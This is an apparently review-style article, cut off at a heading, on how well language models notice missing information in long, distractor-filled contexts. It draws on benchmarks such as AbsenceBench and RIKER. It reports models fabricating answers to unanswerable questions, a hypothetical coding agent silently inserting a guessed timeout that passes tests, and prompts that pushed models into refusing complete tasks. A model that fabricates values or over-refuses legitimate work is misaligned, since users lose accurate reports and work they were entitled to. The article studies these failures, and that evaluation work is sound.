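# Can language models notice missing information when surrounded by irrelevant context?

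## What it takes to test whether a model notices a gap

A large language model draws on what it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including documents, code and the results of tool calls. Most research on long contexts tests whether a model can find a fact in that text. Absence detection is the complementary ability to recognise that the text lacks information needed for a task.

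Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a model that works in steps, calling tools such as file search) to connect its shop to a new payment provider. The code needs a timeout, the number of seconds to wait for the provider before trying again. The provider's contract specifies that number, but nobody has copied it into the repository. The repository contains timeouts for the database and the old payment provider, and a test file with a placeholder of 30 seconds. If the agent writes 30 into the new settings, the code will run and pass its tests, and the company may discover the mistake only after charging some customers twice. The agent should instead report that the value is missing and ask for it.

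If the number had been in a settings file, the task would have required retrieval, which means finding and using information in the supplied material. Writing in the 30 seconds is fabrication because it supplies a specific value that the material does not support. Everything in the repository that does not help with the task is a distractor. The shop's French translations are distractors that are easy to rule out. The old provider's timeout is a hard negative, which is a distractor that resembles the question in topic or wording but does not contain the answer.

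Abstention means declining to answer or act, or saying that information is missing. It is broader than absence detection, because a model can decline for other reasons. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests of whether models abstain when they should, lists six reasons to abstain, including false premises and questions whose answer nobody knows. The payment job falls under its "underspecified context" category, where adding information to the context would make the question answerable. Other researchers describe this in terms of whether the context is "sufficient". A model that declined the job because it declines most requests involving money would have abstained without detecting the missing information.

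### Why absence is harder to establish

One matching passage is enough to show that a fact is present. A programmer who finds the line with the provider's timeout can stop reading, even with ten thousand files left. To show that the timeout is missing, the programmer has to check every place it might be and recognise it in any form, including a default in one file that is multiplied by a number in another. A complete copy to compare against would shorten the work. AbsenceBench, a test with deleted lines, provides such a copy, but a repository with a missing value seldom has one.

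Removing the answer changes the effect of distractors. The old provider's timeout competes with a better match when the right timeout is in the repository, but it may be the best match available when the right one is missing, and the model then has to reject it along with every other near miss. As an invented example, suppose a model had a 1% chance of mistaking any given hard negative for the answer, independently each time. It would make at least one such mistake in about 10% of tasks with ten hard negatives (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and in about 63% of tasks with a hundred. Real models do not check passages one by one and their errors are surely not independent, so this calculation is only a reason to suspect that more hard negatives lead to more errors.

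Irrelevant text can also cause false alarms, where a model reports a gap or abstains even though everything it needs is present. More text gives the model more chances to overlook a fact, which it may then report as missing. Reasoning alone can't establish whether false alarms or missed gaps will increase faster as irrelevant text is added.

### Four cells

Testing whether a model notices a gap requires two versions of each task, one with a fact needed for the answer and one without it, and both should be run with few distractors and with many. The model should give the right answer when the fact is present and report that the fact is missing when it is absent. The scores below are invented.

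| Share of correct responses (invented) | Few distractors | Many distractors | Loss from distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact present | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Fact absent | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The relevant measure is how much distractors lower the score when the fact is absent minus how much they lower it when the fact is present, here 30 − 10 = 20 points. If the score with the fact present had also fallen by 30 points, from 95% to 65%, the difference would be zero. Distractors would then have made the model worse at the task in general, without especially harming its ability to notice missing information.

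A study that only removes the fact would show the 30-point fall but could not distinguish these two situations. A study that compares results with the fact present and absent at a single level of distractors would show a 15-point deficit on the left of the table, or a 35-point deficit on the right, but not whether the distractors affected it.

Researchers developed tests for missing information and for irrelevant context separately. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, although it contains a plausible wrong answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an early test of distraction in large language models. It adds one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, which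 remain solvable. For example, a problem about Jessica's age includes a sentence about the age of Claire's father.

The test needs two versions of each task, one complete and one with a fact missing, that are otherwise identical. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to testing tool-using agents. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the complete task and abstains on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

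The fact must also be truly missing, which is hard to guarantee. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7 could be answered. In a repository, the model might infer the value from other files or, if it is a common default, remember it from training. The contractual timeout is a good test item because the model can't recover it either way.

Adding distractors usually makes the context longer, and experiments described below show that length alone worsens performance. To attribute a drop in performance to the distractors, an experimenter also has to keep the length fixed, for example by adding neutral text to the version with few distractors.

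### Why more refusals do not mean better detection

A model can raise its score on tasks with a missing fact by reporting gaps more often on all tasks, whether or not a fact is missing. On SQuAD 2.0, a program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9 out of 100 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, while the best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3. A test therefore has to include tasks with the fact present and score them separately.

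Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, combines the two. The hit rate is the share of tasks with a real gap on which the model reports one. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete tasks on which it reports a gap anyway. The measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means that the model reports gaps equally often whether or not there is one.

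A model that flags 60% of gaps with 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. A second model that flags 80% of gaps with 42% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.20, or about 1.0. The second model catches a third more gaps because it has a lower threshold for flagging, but it is no better at telling a gap from a complete task. Signal detection theory measures that threshold separately as the criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is about +0.3 for the first model and −0.3 for the second.

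Liu and colleagues added a strict warning to their agents' instructions, telling them to check each request and never guess missing details. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 92.9% of the tasks that called for it, up from 79.0%, but its false alarms rose from 18.8% to 40.7%. Its d′, which measures how well it told the two kinds of task apart, barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, and the share of pairs in which it got both tasks right fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Gemini 3 Flash, which was much readier to act before the warning, became better at telling them apart. Its correct abstentions rose from 44.0% to 75.1%, while its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 11.5%, and its d′ went from 1.49 to 1.90. A prompt can therefore improve discrimination somewhat, but Liu and colleagues wrote this one knowing which kinds of trouble their test contained. A company deploying an agent would not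 know this in advance.

Overall accuracy can also hide the difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. To improve, Gemma would need to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

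The four-cell difference can be misread in the same way. To use invented numbers again, a model might flag 80% of real gaps and 20% of complete tasks when distractors are few, and 60% and 8% when they are many. Its d′ is about 1.7 both times. If false alarms are its only errors on complete tasks, its score with the fact present rises from 80% to 92%, while its score with the fact absent falls from 80% to 60%. The difference in losses is 20 − (−12) = 32 points, larger than in the table, and all of it comes from a greater readiness to answer. The result is just as bad for the company with the wrong timeout, but it may be easier to fix, because a prompt can shift a model's readiness to answer. Liu and colleagues tried the strict warning on three models, and it moved the criterion of all three.

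The simple formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in both kinds of task, so a difference between 1.1 and 1.0 is too small to rely on. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out a version for unequal spreads, which needs graded confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no responses. d′ also ignores wrong answers on complete tasks. A model that copies the old provider's timeout when the right one is in the next file has failed without raising a false alarm, so a careful study counts wrong answers and false alarms separately.

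### When the fact is there

Far more is known about the half of the design in which the fact is present. Its standard test is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester puts a known sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text (Kamradt used Paul Graham's essays) and asks a question that the sentence answers. Current models score almost perfectly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the question and the needle usually share words, so the test mostly measures literal matching. The needle is also always present, so a model that never reports a gap loses no points.

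Chroma, a company that works on retrieval, tested 18 models on harder versions of the test and found that they became less reliable on all of them as the input grew. In one version, the models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the haystack also held near misses, such as advice from a professor or advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed. Adding one near miss lowered scores, and adding four lowered them further. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to state incorrectly that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

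*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of different kinds of distractor. The researchers took eleven existing tests, covering document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use, and added either a random document, a random chat history or a hard negative that a language model had written for the question. They filtered out additions that might help, and the correct answer stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with hard negatives. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to the worst scores, and the drops varied widely between tests. With hard negatives, the score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine several documents, and from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

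Lee and colleagues also found that as distractors came to resemble the question more closely, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator helped when the context was clean but hurt when it was noisy. Their most successful remedy was a training reward for picking out the useful passage, which has no obvious application when no passage is useful.

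Other studies vary the density of distractors separately from context length. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5 did worse as distractors became denser at a constant context length. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors within 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that the harm does not grow linearly with that share. An experiment with only two levels, "few" and "many", could therefore miss most of the effect if the levels are poorly chosen.

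Newer models still have this difficulty. In MRCR, a demanding test, a model must find a particular instance of a request among many similar ones in a long conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on the test's second version at 256,000 tokens, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%, on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests models on long, fragmented medical records. A single pass rate cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the records and how much from the medicine.

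A longer prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the added text contains nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between, and checked separately whether the model could recite the evidence word for word. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them still dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy fell less, but still fell, when the filler was replaced with blank spaces. Du and colleagues also masked the filler in two small open models so that they could not attend to it at all, and accuracy still fell substantially. The larger commercial models generally lost less accuracy with blank spaces, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost none on a simple task of adding up variables.

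One of their examples shows a false alarm. The task is to find x3, given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. In the short version, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it copies out the conditions correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it writes that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot determine x3. If the experimenters had deleted that value, the same response would have counted as a correct detection.

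## Finding deleted lines when both versions are in view

A model should find missing text most easily when it can compare the incomplete version with the complete one. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about 10% of the elements of a document, such as the lines of a poem, then gave the model both versions and asked it to list the deleted elements. For a poem of 300 lines, a perfect answer would contain the 30 or so deleted lines and nothing else.

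The test uses three kinds of document, one of which is poetry. The poems come from the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus and run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt describes a student who is learning a poem by heart, gives the complete poem and then the student's recitation, and asks which lines the student missed.

The number sequences are synthetic. Each starts between 0 and 9,999 and contains numbers a fixed step apart, in ascending, descending or random order. If the original begins 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy begins 117, 125, 129, the answer should include 121. In an ordered sequence like this one, the jump from 117 to 125 shows that a number is missing even without the original.

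A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. Programmers read it as a diff, a listing that marks added lines with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign, and includes some unchanged lines around them for context. Fu and colleagues collected diffs with 10 to 200 changed lines from the 20 GitHub repositories with the most pull requests. They deleted only changed lines that occur once in the diff, and told the model to ignore unchanged lines.

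The full input, with both versions, averages 5,000 tokens, which is short compared with needle tests. Fu and colleagues report 4,302 test items, but the three parts listed in the project's code repository, harvey-fin's *AbsenceBench* (2025), add up to 3,278 (1,191 poems, 1,200 number sequences and 887 pull requests).

### Scoring a list of missing lines

Suppose that ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, of which six are right. Its precision, the share of listed lines that are really missing, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of missing lines that it lists, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

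F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

AbsenceBench uses micro F1, which adds up the right, wrong and overlooked lines across all documents of one kind, then calculates F1 from the totals. A poem with 90 deleted lines therefore affects the score more than a poem with ten.

Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a model could get 100% by copying out the whole original. Copying would give a precision of about 10% and an F1 of about 18 out of 100. Mixtral-8x7B had an F1 of 4.9 on the poems, so it would have done better by copying.

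F1 penalises both overlooked lines and lines wrongly reported as missing. But AbsenceBench has no set of intact documents, and the question to the student's helper ("What lines did I miss?") implies that some lines are missing. The test therefore measures whether a model can identify what is missing when told to look. It doesn't measure how often the model would report a gap in a complete document. In the payment job from the previous section, the agent would not be told to look for missing information.

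### Scores in 2025 and since

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without reasoning. These are some of the results.

| Micro F1, 2025 | Average | Pull requests | Poems | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
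| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

The best average was 71.2, and no model scored above 40.0 on pull requests. Mixtral scored lowest, though it has a perfect score on the needle test at the same length.

Some of the earlier AbsenceBench results are now out of date. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *Croissant Tasks*, as part of a study of whether coding agents can rebuild a published test from its description. With the original prompts, Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 98.6 on poems, 100.0 on number sequences and 44.7 on pull requests.

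Those scores required changes to the procedure. On the first full run, the model stopped following its instructions on some long prompts, and F1 pooled across all items was only 71.3. Benjelloun and colleagues split the work into chunks of 80 rows, added checks that the output was complete and in order, and reran some of the chunks, after which the pooled score rose to 96.1. So the model can find nearly all the missing lines in a poem, but it did not do so reliably in a single pass.

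On the pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 failed in a different way, by reporting too many lines as missing. An average diff lacked 3.8 lines, and the model listed 13.1. It found 99.9% of the deleted lines (recall), but only 28.8% of the lines it listed had been deleted (precision). A low F1 on this part of the test therefore does not necessarily mean that a model overlooks gaps. A developer who relied on this model would rarely miss a deletion but would waste time checking lines that were not missing.

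Scores for the strongest models of 2026 are harder to find. In June 2026, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top. Newer models probably do at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on poems and numbers, but it is unclear whether they still over-report on pull requests.

### Insertions and deletions

Models in 2025 might have struggled because they had to compare two long documents and report dozens of changes, rather than because the lines were missing. Fu and colleagues tested this by inserting lines about Harry Potter characters into the poems and diffs, at the same rate as the deletions, and asking three models which lines were extra.

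When finding insertions, all three models had F1 scores of about 99.5 on the poems. On pull requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.1, GPT-4.1-mini 92.1 and Llama 4 Maverick 86.2. Averaged over the models and both kinds of document, F1 was 95.6 for insertions and 38.8 for deletions. The paper reports this difference as a "56.9%" drop, but the figure is in F1 points.

The format, length and number of changes were about the same in both tasks, so they can't explain a gap that large. But the inserted lines were also much easier to recognise. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem, and the prompt includes the topic of the inserted lines, so a model can find them without using the original. A deleted line resembles the rest of the poem, so a model can find it only by comparing the two versions.

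A closer control would use the same pair of texts for both tasks. If a 300-line poem loses 30 lines, an experimenter could present the 270-line version as the original and the full poem as the recitation, then ask which lines the student added. The correct answer would be the same 30 lines. If models did much better on this question, their difficulty would be with noticing absence. If they did just as badly, it would be with comparing two similar texts line by line. The existing control shows that deletions are harder to find than conspicuous insertions. This is a fair comparison with the needle test, where the needle is usually conspicuous too.

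### Reasoning, length and the number of deletions

Reasoning before the answer raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6. Fu and colleagues report a gain of 7.9%, a relative figure equal to about 5 points. Reasoning added about 8,000 tokens per item, more than the whole input. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the document, and the researchers suspect that models were writing out the original again to find the gaps. Other reasoning models still did badly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 30.4, well below GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning.

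The layout of the prompt made a bigger difference on poems. The standard prompt labels each version before showing it. When the researchers instead identified the original and the copy after showing both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1. GPT-4.1-mini's score on number sequences fell from 54.2 to 42.5, while scores on pull requests hardly fell. The opening instructions still asked for the missing lines, so only the position of the labels changed.

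To study the effect of length, Fu and colleagues made a second set of documents in which the chance of deletion varied at random between 0 and 50%. They fitted a straight line to each model's scores against input length. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, averaged 0.55 for poems, 0.19 for number sequences and 0.08 for pull requests. Longer poems were clearly harder, even below 5,000 tokens. Some of the difference in R² between poems and pull requests may be an artefact, because R² tends to be higher where lengths vary more, and the poems varied a great deal in length.

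The extra text in a longer poem also differs from the blank spaces and filler that Du and colleagues added to their problems, because any extra line may be missing from the copy and the model has to check each one. A longer poem is more work, so the effect of length here is not evidence about the effect of irrelevant text.

In the same experiment, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because deletions come in longer runs when there are more of them. If half the lines are deleted at random, the average gap is two lines long, and a model that has found the start of a gap can keep copying from the original. If a tenth are deleted, the average gap is 1.1 lines, and the model has to find nearly every missing line separately.

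F1 would be lower for poems with fewer missing lines even if the models were equally good at finding few and many deletions. For example, a model might catch 80% of the missing lines and wrongly report 5% of the lines that are still there. In a 100-line poem with 50 lines missing, it would on average catch 40, overlook ten and wrongly report 2.5, for an F1 of 86. With ten missing, it would catch eight, overlook two and wrongly report 4.5, for an F1 of 71. With two missing, F1 would be 38. The score falls because false reports make up a larger share of the lines the model reports. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each deletion rate would show how much of the effect remains without this distortion.

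False alarms are a practical problem whichever explanation is right. In the payment job, a single number is missing from an entire repository. If a checker wrongly flagged even 1% of the lines, the one real gap would be hard to find among the false ones.

### Whether attention can register a gap

Fu and colleagues propose that the cause lies in the architecture of the models. Large language models are generally Transformers, networks that move information between positions in a text by a mechanism called attention. At each position the model computes a query, a list of numbers that it compares with another such list, the key, at each position up to that point. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight of position j is

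exp(q · k_j) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i),

where q is the query, k_j is the key at position j, and the sum runs over all available positions. The weights add up to 1, and the model takes in information from each position in proportion to its weight.

One possible explanation for why models overlook deletions is that a gap gives attention nothing to match. A question about a needle can produce a query that matches the needle's key, but a deleted line has no position in the shortened text, and so no key there.

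To test the idea, the researchers marked each deletion with a placeholder. One version used the words "missing line" in angle brackets, and the other used a row of ten underscores. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of document.

| Micro F1 | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
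| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The paper's headline figure is a relative gain of 35.7%, averaged over the two placeholders. The written label alone gave 41.9%. The label added 16 to 22 points, depending on the model, and the underscores added 11 to 14. The largest single gain was on pull requests, where Claude's score rose from 35.7 to 64.9.

These are big improvements, but they don't isolate the effect of attention. A placeholder gives the model a position to attend to, but it also shows where a line is missing and how many are missing, since there is one for each deleted line. The model then only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the one that follows it, so the task becomes retrieval and no longer requires detecting the omission. A person would find the marked version easier for the same reason.

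The difference between the two placeholders supports the same conclusion. Both supply a position, but the label helped each model more than the underscores did, so the marker's meaning must matter too. A cleaner test would put the same neutral mark after every line of the copy, whether or not the next line is missing. Attention would then have a position at every gap, but the mark wouldn't reveal where the gaps were. In a sense, this test has already been run, because every line in AbsenceBench ends with a line break. The models had a position between the two neighbours of each deleted line and still did poorly.

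The theory itself also has a problem, at least for this test. The deleted line is missing from the copy but not from the context, because the original is there too, and in the original the line has a key like any other. A model could find the gap by looking up each line of the copy in the original and checking whether the same line comes next in both. Each step uses only text that is present, so attention has something to attend to, though the comparison may be hard to learn or to repeat hundreds of times without a mistake.

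Attention can respond to the absence of a word. Attention weights add up to 1, so when a word is missing, the others get more weight and the result changes. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for simple rules that describe when the features computed by attention become active. Many of the rules depended on a particular word being absent, and over a quarter of the features in the first layer alone had such rules. Responding to the absence of one particular word is much simpler than finding an arbitrary missing line, so this doesn't explain how a model would solve AbsenceBench.

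Claude Sonnet 4's results also count against the idea that attention can't detect gaps. The model is presumably still a Transformer, yet it scored 98.6 on poems with no placeholders. Benjelloun and colleagues capped its answers at 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than the average poem in the test, so it usually can't have reached that score by writing out the whole poem again. More suitable training seems a likelier explanation for the improvement than a change in what attention can do in principle.

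The attention hypothesis may still hold in a weaker form, in which Transformers can learn to notice gaps but find it harder than learning to notice insertions. It may also be more relevant when the original is not in the context, since there is then no key for the missing fact. Settling this would require experiments on what happens inside a model when a fact is missing, and AbsenceBench evaluates only answers.

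### Why this is not a test of distraction

Fu and colleagues deliberately kept the task simple. An ordinary program can compare the two versions and list the differences in time proportional to their length, and a coding agent could run one instead of reading the texts itself. That makes failure striking, but success would show little about harder kinds of absence, as the researchers point out. A proof with a missing step or a clinical note that leaves out an allergy usually comes with no complete version to compare it against, so the model has to work out what should have been there.

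AbsenceBench also contains almost no irrelevant material, because any line of a poem or number sequence might be one that the copy lacks. In the four-cell design from the previous section, the 56.9-point gap between insertions and deletions is a difference between the rows, with distractors close to zero throughout. The gap is evidence of an absence deficit in the models of 2025, but not that distractors make the deficit worse.

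The unchanged lines in a diff come closest to being distractors. Benjelloun and colleagues also ran the test with a more generic prompt that didn't focus on changed lines. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly reported 20,071 lines with this prompt, up from 8,277 with the original, and its F1 on pull requests fell from 44.7 to 23.4. The model may have confused the lines it should check with the lines around them. But the whole prompt differed between the two runs, while the number of unchanged lines stayed the same.

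A direct test would be easy to build from the same material. Researchers could surround each pair of poems with other poems, by the same poet in one condition and by different poets in another, and keep the total length fixed. If the score for detecting deletions then fell further than the score for detecting equally inconspicuous insertions, distractors would be harming absence detection specifically.

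## Asking long document collections about things they never mention

AbsenceBench gives the model a complete text to compare against, but most people who ask a model about a stack of documents have no complete version to provide. A property company might ask for the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The model has to find the right lease, see that it doesn't mention pets, and ignore the pet deposits in all the company's other leases.

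RIKER, a benchmark by JV Roig of the AI company Kamiwaza, includes this kind of question and ordinary questions about the same kinds of document. It repeats both with more documents in the context, so it covers all four conditions of the design described earlier, with the fact present or absent and with less or more irrelevant material.

### Inventing the facts first

Anyone who writes an unanswerable question about real documents has to check that nothing in them answers it. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this check by generating documents from known facts. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, and records which optional clauses each document has or lacks. It then generates the documents from templates, without a language model. The documents are commercial leases, sales agents' field reports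 and staff evaluations, and the same people appear in all three types.

A model can't have learned these facts in training. The database shows exactly which questions have an answer, and the program grades each response against it.

The questions come in twelve levels. Questions in levels L01 to L04 concern a single document. Some ask for a fact the document states outright, such as the monthly rent, and others need a small inference, such as working out the length of a lease from its dates. Roig calls accuracy on these levels "grounding". Questions in levels L05 to L10 require combining several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases, and their results mix too many kinds of error to be useful here.

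The questions in the last two levels have no answer in the documents. L11 questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, with names taken from the unused part of the same pool. L12 questions are about a field that a document lacks, such as the early termination fee in a lease without one. The only correct response is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and the fabrication rate is the share of L11 and L12 questions that a model gets wrong.

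For L11, the model has to establish that no document matches, while for L12 it has to find the right document and then notice what is missing from it. The payment job from the first section is closer to L12, because the repository contains plenty about the new provider's integration but not the timeout. Roig reports a single rate for both levels, so readers can't tell from the score whether a model is good at one and bad at the other.

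### How often models fabricate

The largest RIKER study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), covers 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Roig tested all 35 with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses words.

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at any temperature, 1.19% at 32,000 tokens. The median model fabricated about 25% of the time at that length. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 again had the lowest rate, 3.19%, and only five of the 26 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%, and the lowest rate was 10.25%, by Qwen3 Next 80B.

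Part of that rise comes from a change in which models were tested. Seven models fabricated less than 10% of the time at 32,000 tokens, but only two of them, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6, accept 200,000 tokens. The rates of individual models are better evidence of how length affects fabrication.

Newer models have also fallen below the 10% floor. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports results for 54 models at 200,000 tokens, counting versions of a model with and without reasoning separately. Eighteen of them fabricated less than 10% of the time. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B fabricated 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 0.7%.

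A model can have a good grounding score and still fabricate often. In Roig's larger study, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air had almost the same grounding accuracy at 32,000 tokens, 90.2% and 91.5%, and would have scored about the same on a needle test. But Llama fabricated 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%.

Models often fabricate much less when they reason before answering, but not always. Without reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super answered 92.5% of Lewis's single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens but fabricated answers to 69.9% of the absence questions. With reasoning, it fabricated answers to 2.0%. Reasoning also lowered GPT-5.4's fabrication rate from 15.9% to 1.6%, but it raised Qwen3.6-27B's from 14.4% to 28.4%.

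### Which ability fails first

RIKER's results at different lengths can show whether extra documents harm absence detection more than they harm retrieval. The table compares the two for ten of the models Lewis reports. Grounding is accuracy on single-document questions, and changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Grounding, 32,000 → 200,000 tokens | Fall | Fabrication, 32,000 → 200,000 tokens | Rise |
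|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 94.3% → 53.0% | 41.3 | 8.3% → 69.5% | 61.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% → 74.9% | 20.4 | 17.6% → 46.7% | 29.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, no reasoning | 92.5% → 85.9% | 6.6 | 69.9% → 86.8% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 92.4% → 81.7% | 10.7 | 14.2% → 27.6% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.7% → 91.7% | 3.0 | 6.4% → 12.0% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4% → 82.9% | 13.5 | 20.8% → 33.4% | 12.6 |
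| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% → 76.0% | 19.7 | 30.9% → 44.3% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 89.0% → 57.9% | 31.1 | 26.9% → 31.4% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 97.1% → 92.1% | 5.0 | 1.6% → 0.7% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 99.1% → 95.4% | 3.7 | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.0 |

Absence detection degraded faster than grounding in the first five models, while grounding degraded faster in the other five. Among the first five, GLM-4.6 has the largest difference, at 20 points. Qwen3-4B has a difference of 27 points in the other direction. It lost more than a third of its ability to find facts, but its already high fabrication rate rose by less than 5 points.

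The ten models are not a representative sample. Across all 54 models, grounding fell more than absence detection in 39, less in 14, and equally in one. On average, grounding fell by about 10 points and absence detection by about 7. The 14 models where absence detection fell more include four versions of Qwen3-Coder-480B and two of Qwen3-Next, so they represent fewer than 14 distinct models.

For most models, adding documents harmed the ability to find facts more than the ability to notice that facts were missing. This is evidence against a general rule that irrelevant material especially harms absence detection. Some models do show that pattern, though, and the harm can be severe. Testing GLM-4.6 at 32,000 tokens, for example, would not have revealed how it behaves at 200,000.

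### The GLM-4.6 collapse in two studies

GLM-4.6 had already failed in Roig's first study, where its fabrication rate rose from 10.2% at 32,000 tokens to 22.9% at 128,000 and 78.6% at 200,000. Its grounding fell from 93.6% to 47.3%. The study had only 110 questions at 32,000 tokens, 301 at 128,000 and 525 at 200,000, and about a tenth of them were about things the documents never mentioned. The 10.2% is therefore based on about 11 questions. Roig ran each question eight times, which reduces the effect of chance in the model's responses but not in the choice of questions.

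Roig also ran a bigger test of ten models, with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions in each of four sets. GLM-4.6 fabricated answers 9.7% of the time. Roig gives the context length as 128,000 tokens in one place and 32,000 in another, but the total token count works out to about 27,500 per question, which fits the shorter length. The result therefore supports the low fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens.

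In Roig's larger study, GLM-4.6 fabricated answers 7.0% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 13.8% at 128,000 and 69.5% at 200,000. These rates are lower than the first study's partly because they come from the best of four temperatures at each length, while the first study used a single temperature of 0.4. The larger study also had new documents and more questions. The difference hardly matters, because the rate rose by more than 60 points in both studies.

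The choice of study matters more for Qwen3-Next-80B. In the first study, its fabrication rate seemed to drop from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, which Roig suspected was due to the small number of questions. At 32,000 tokens, the rate was 19.9% in the bigger test and 7.0% in the larger study, where it rose slightly with length. Too few questions can explain the 40.9% but probably not the gap between 19.9% and 7.0%, so comparing lengths within a study is safer than comparing rates between studies.

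### When more text means fewer fabrications

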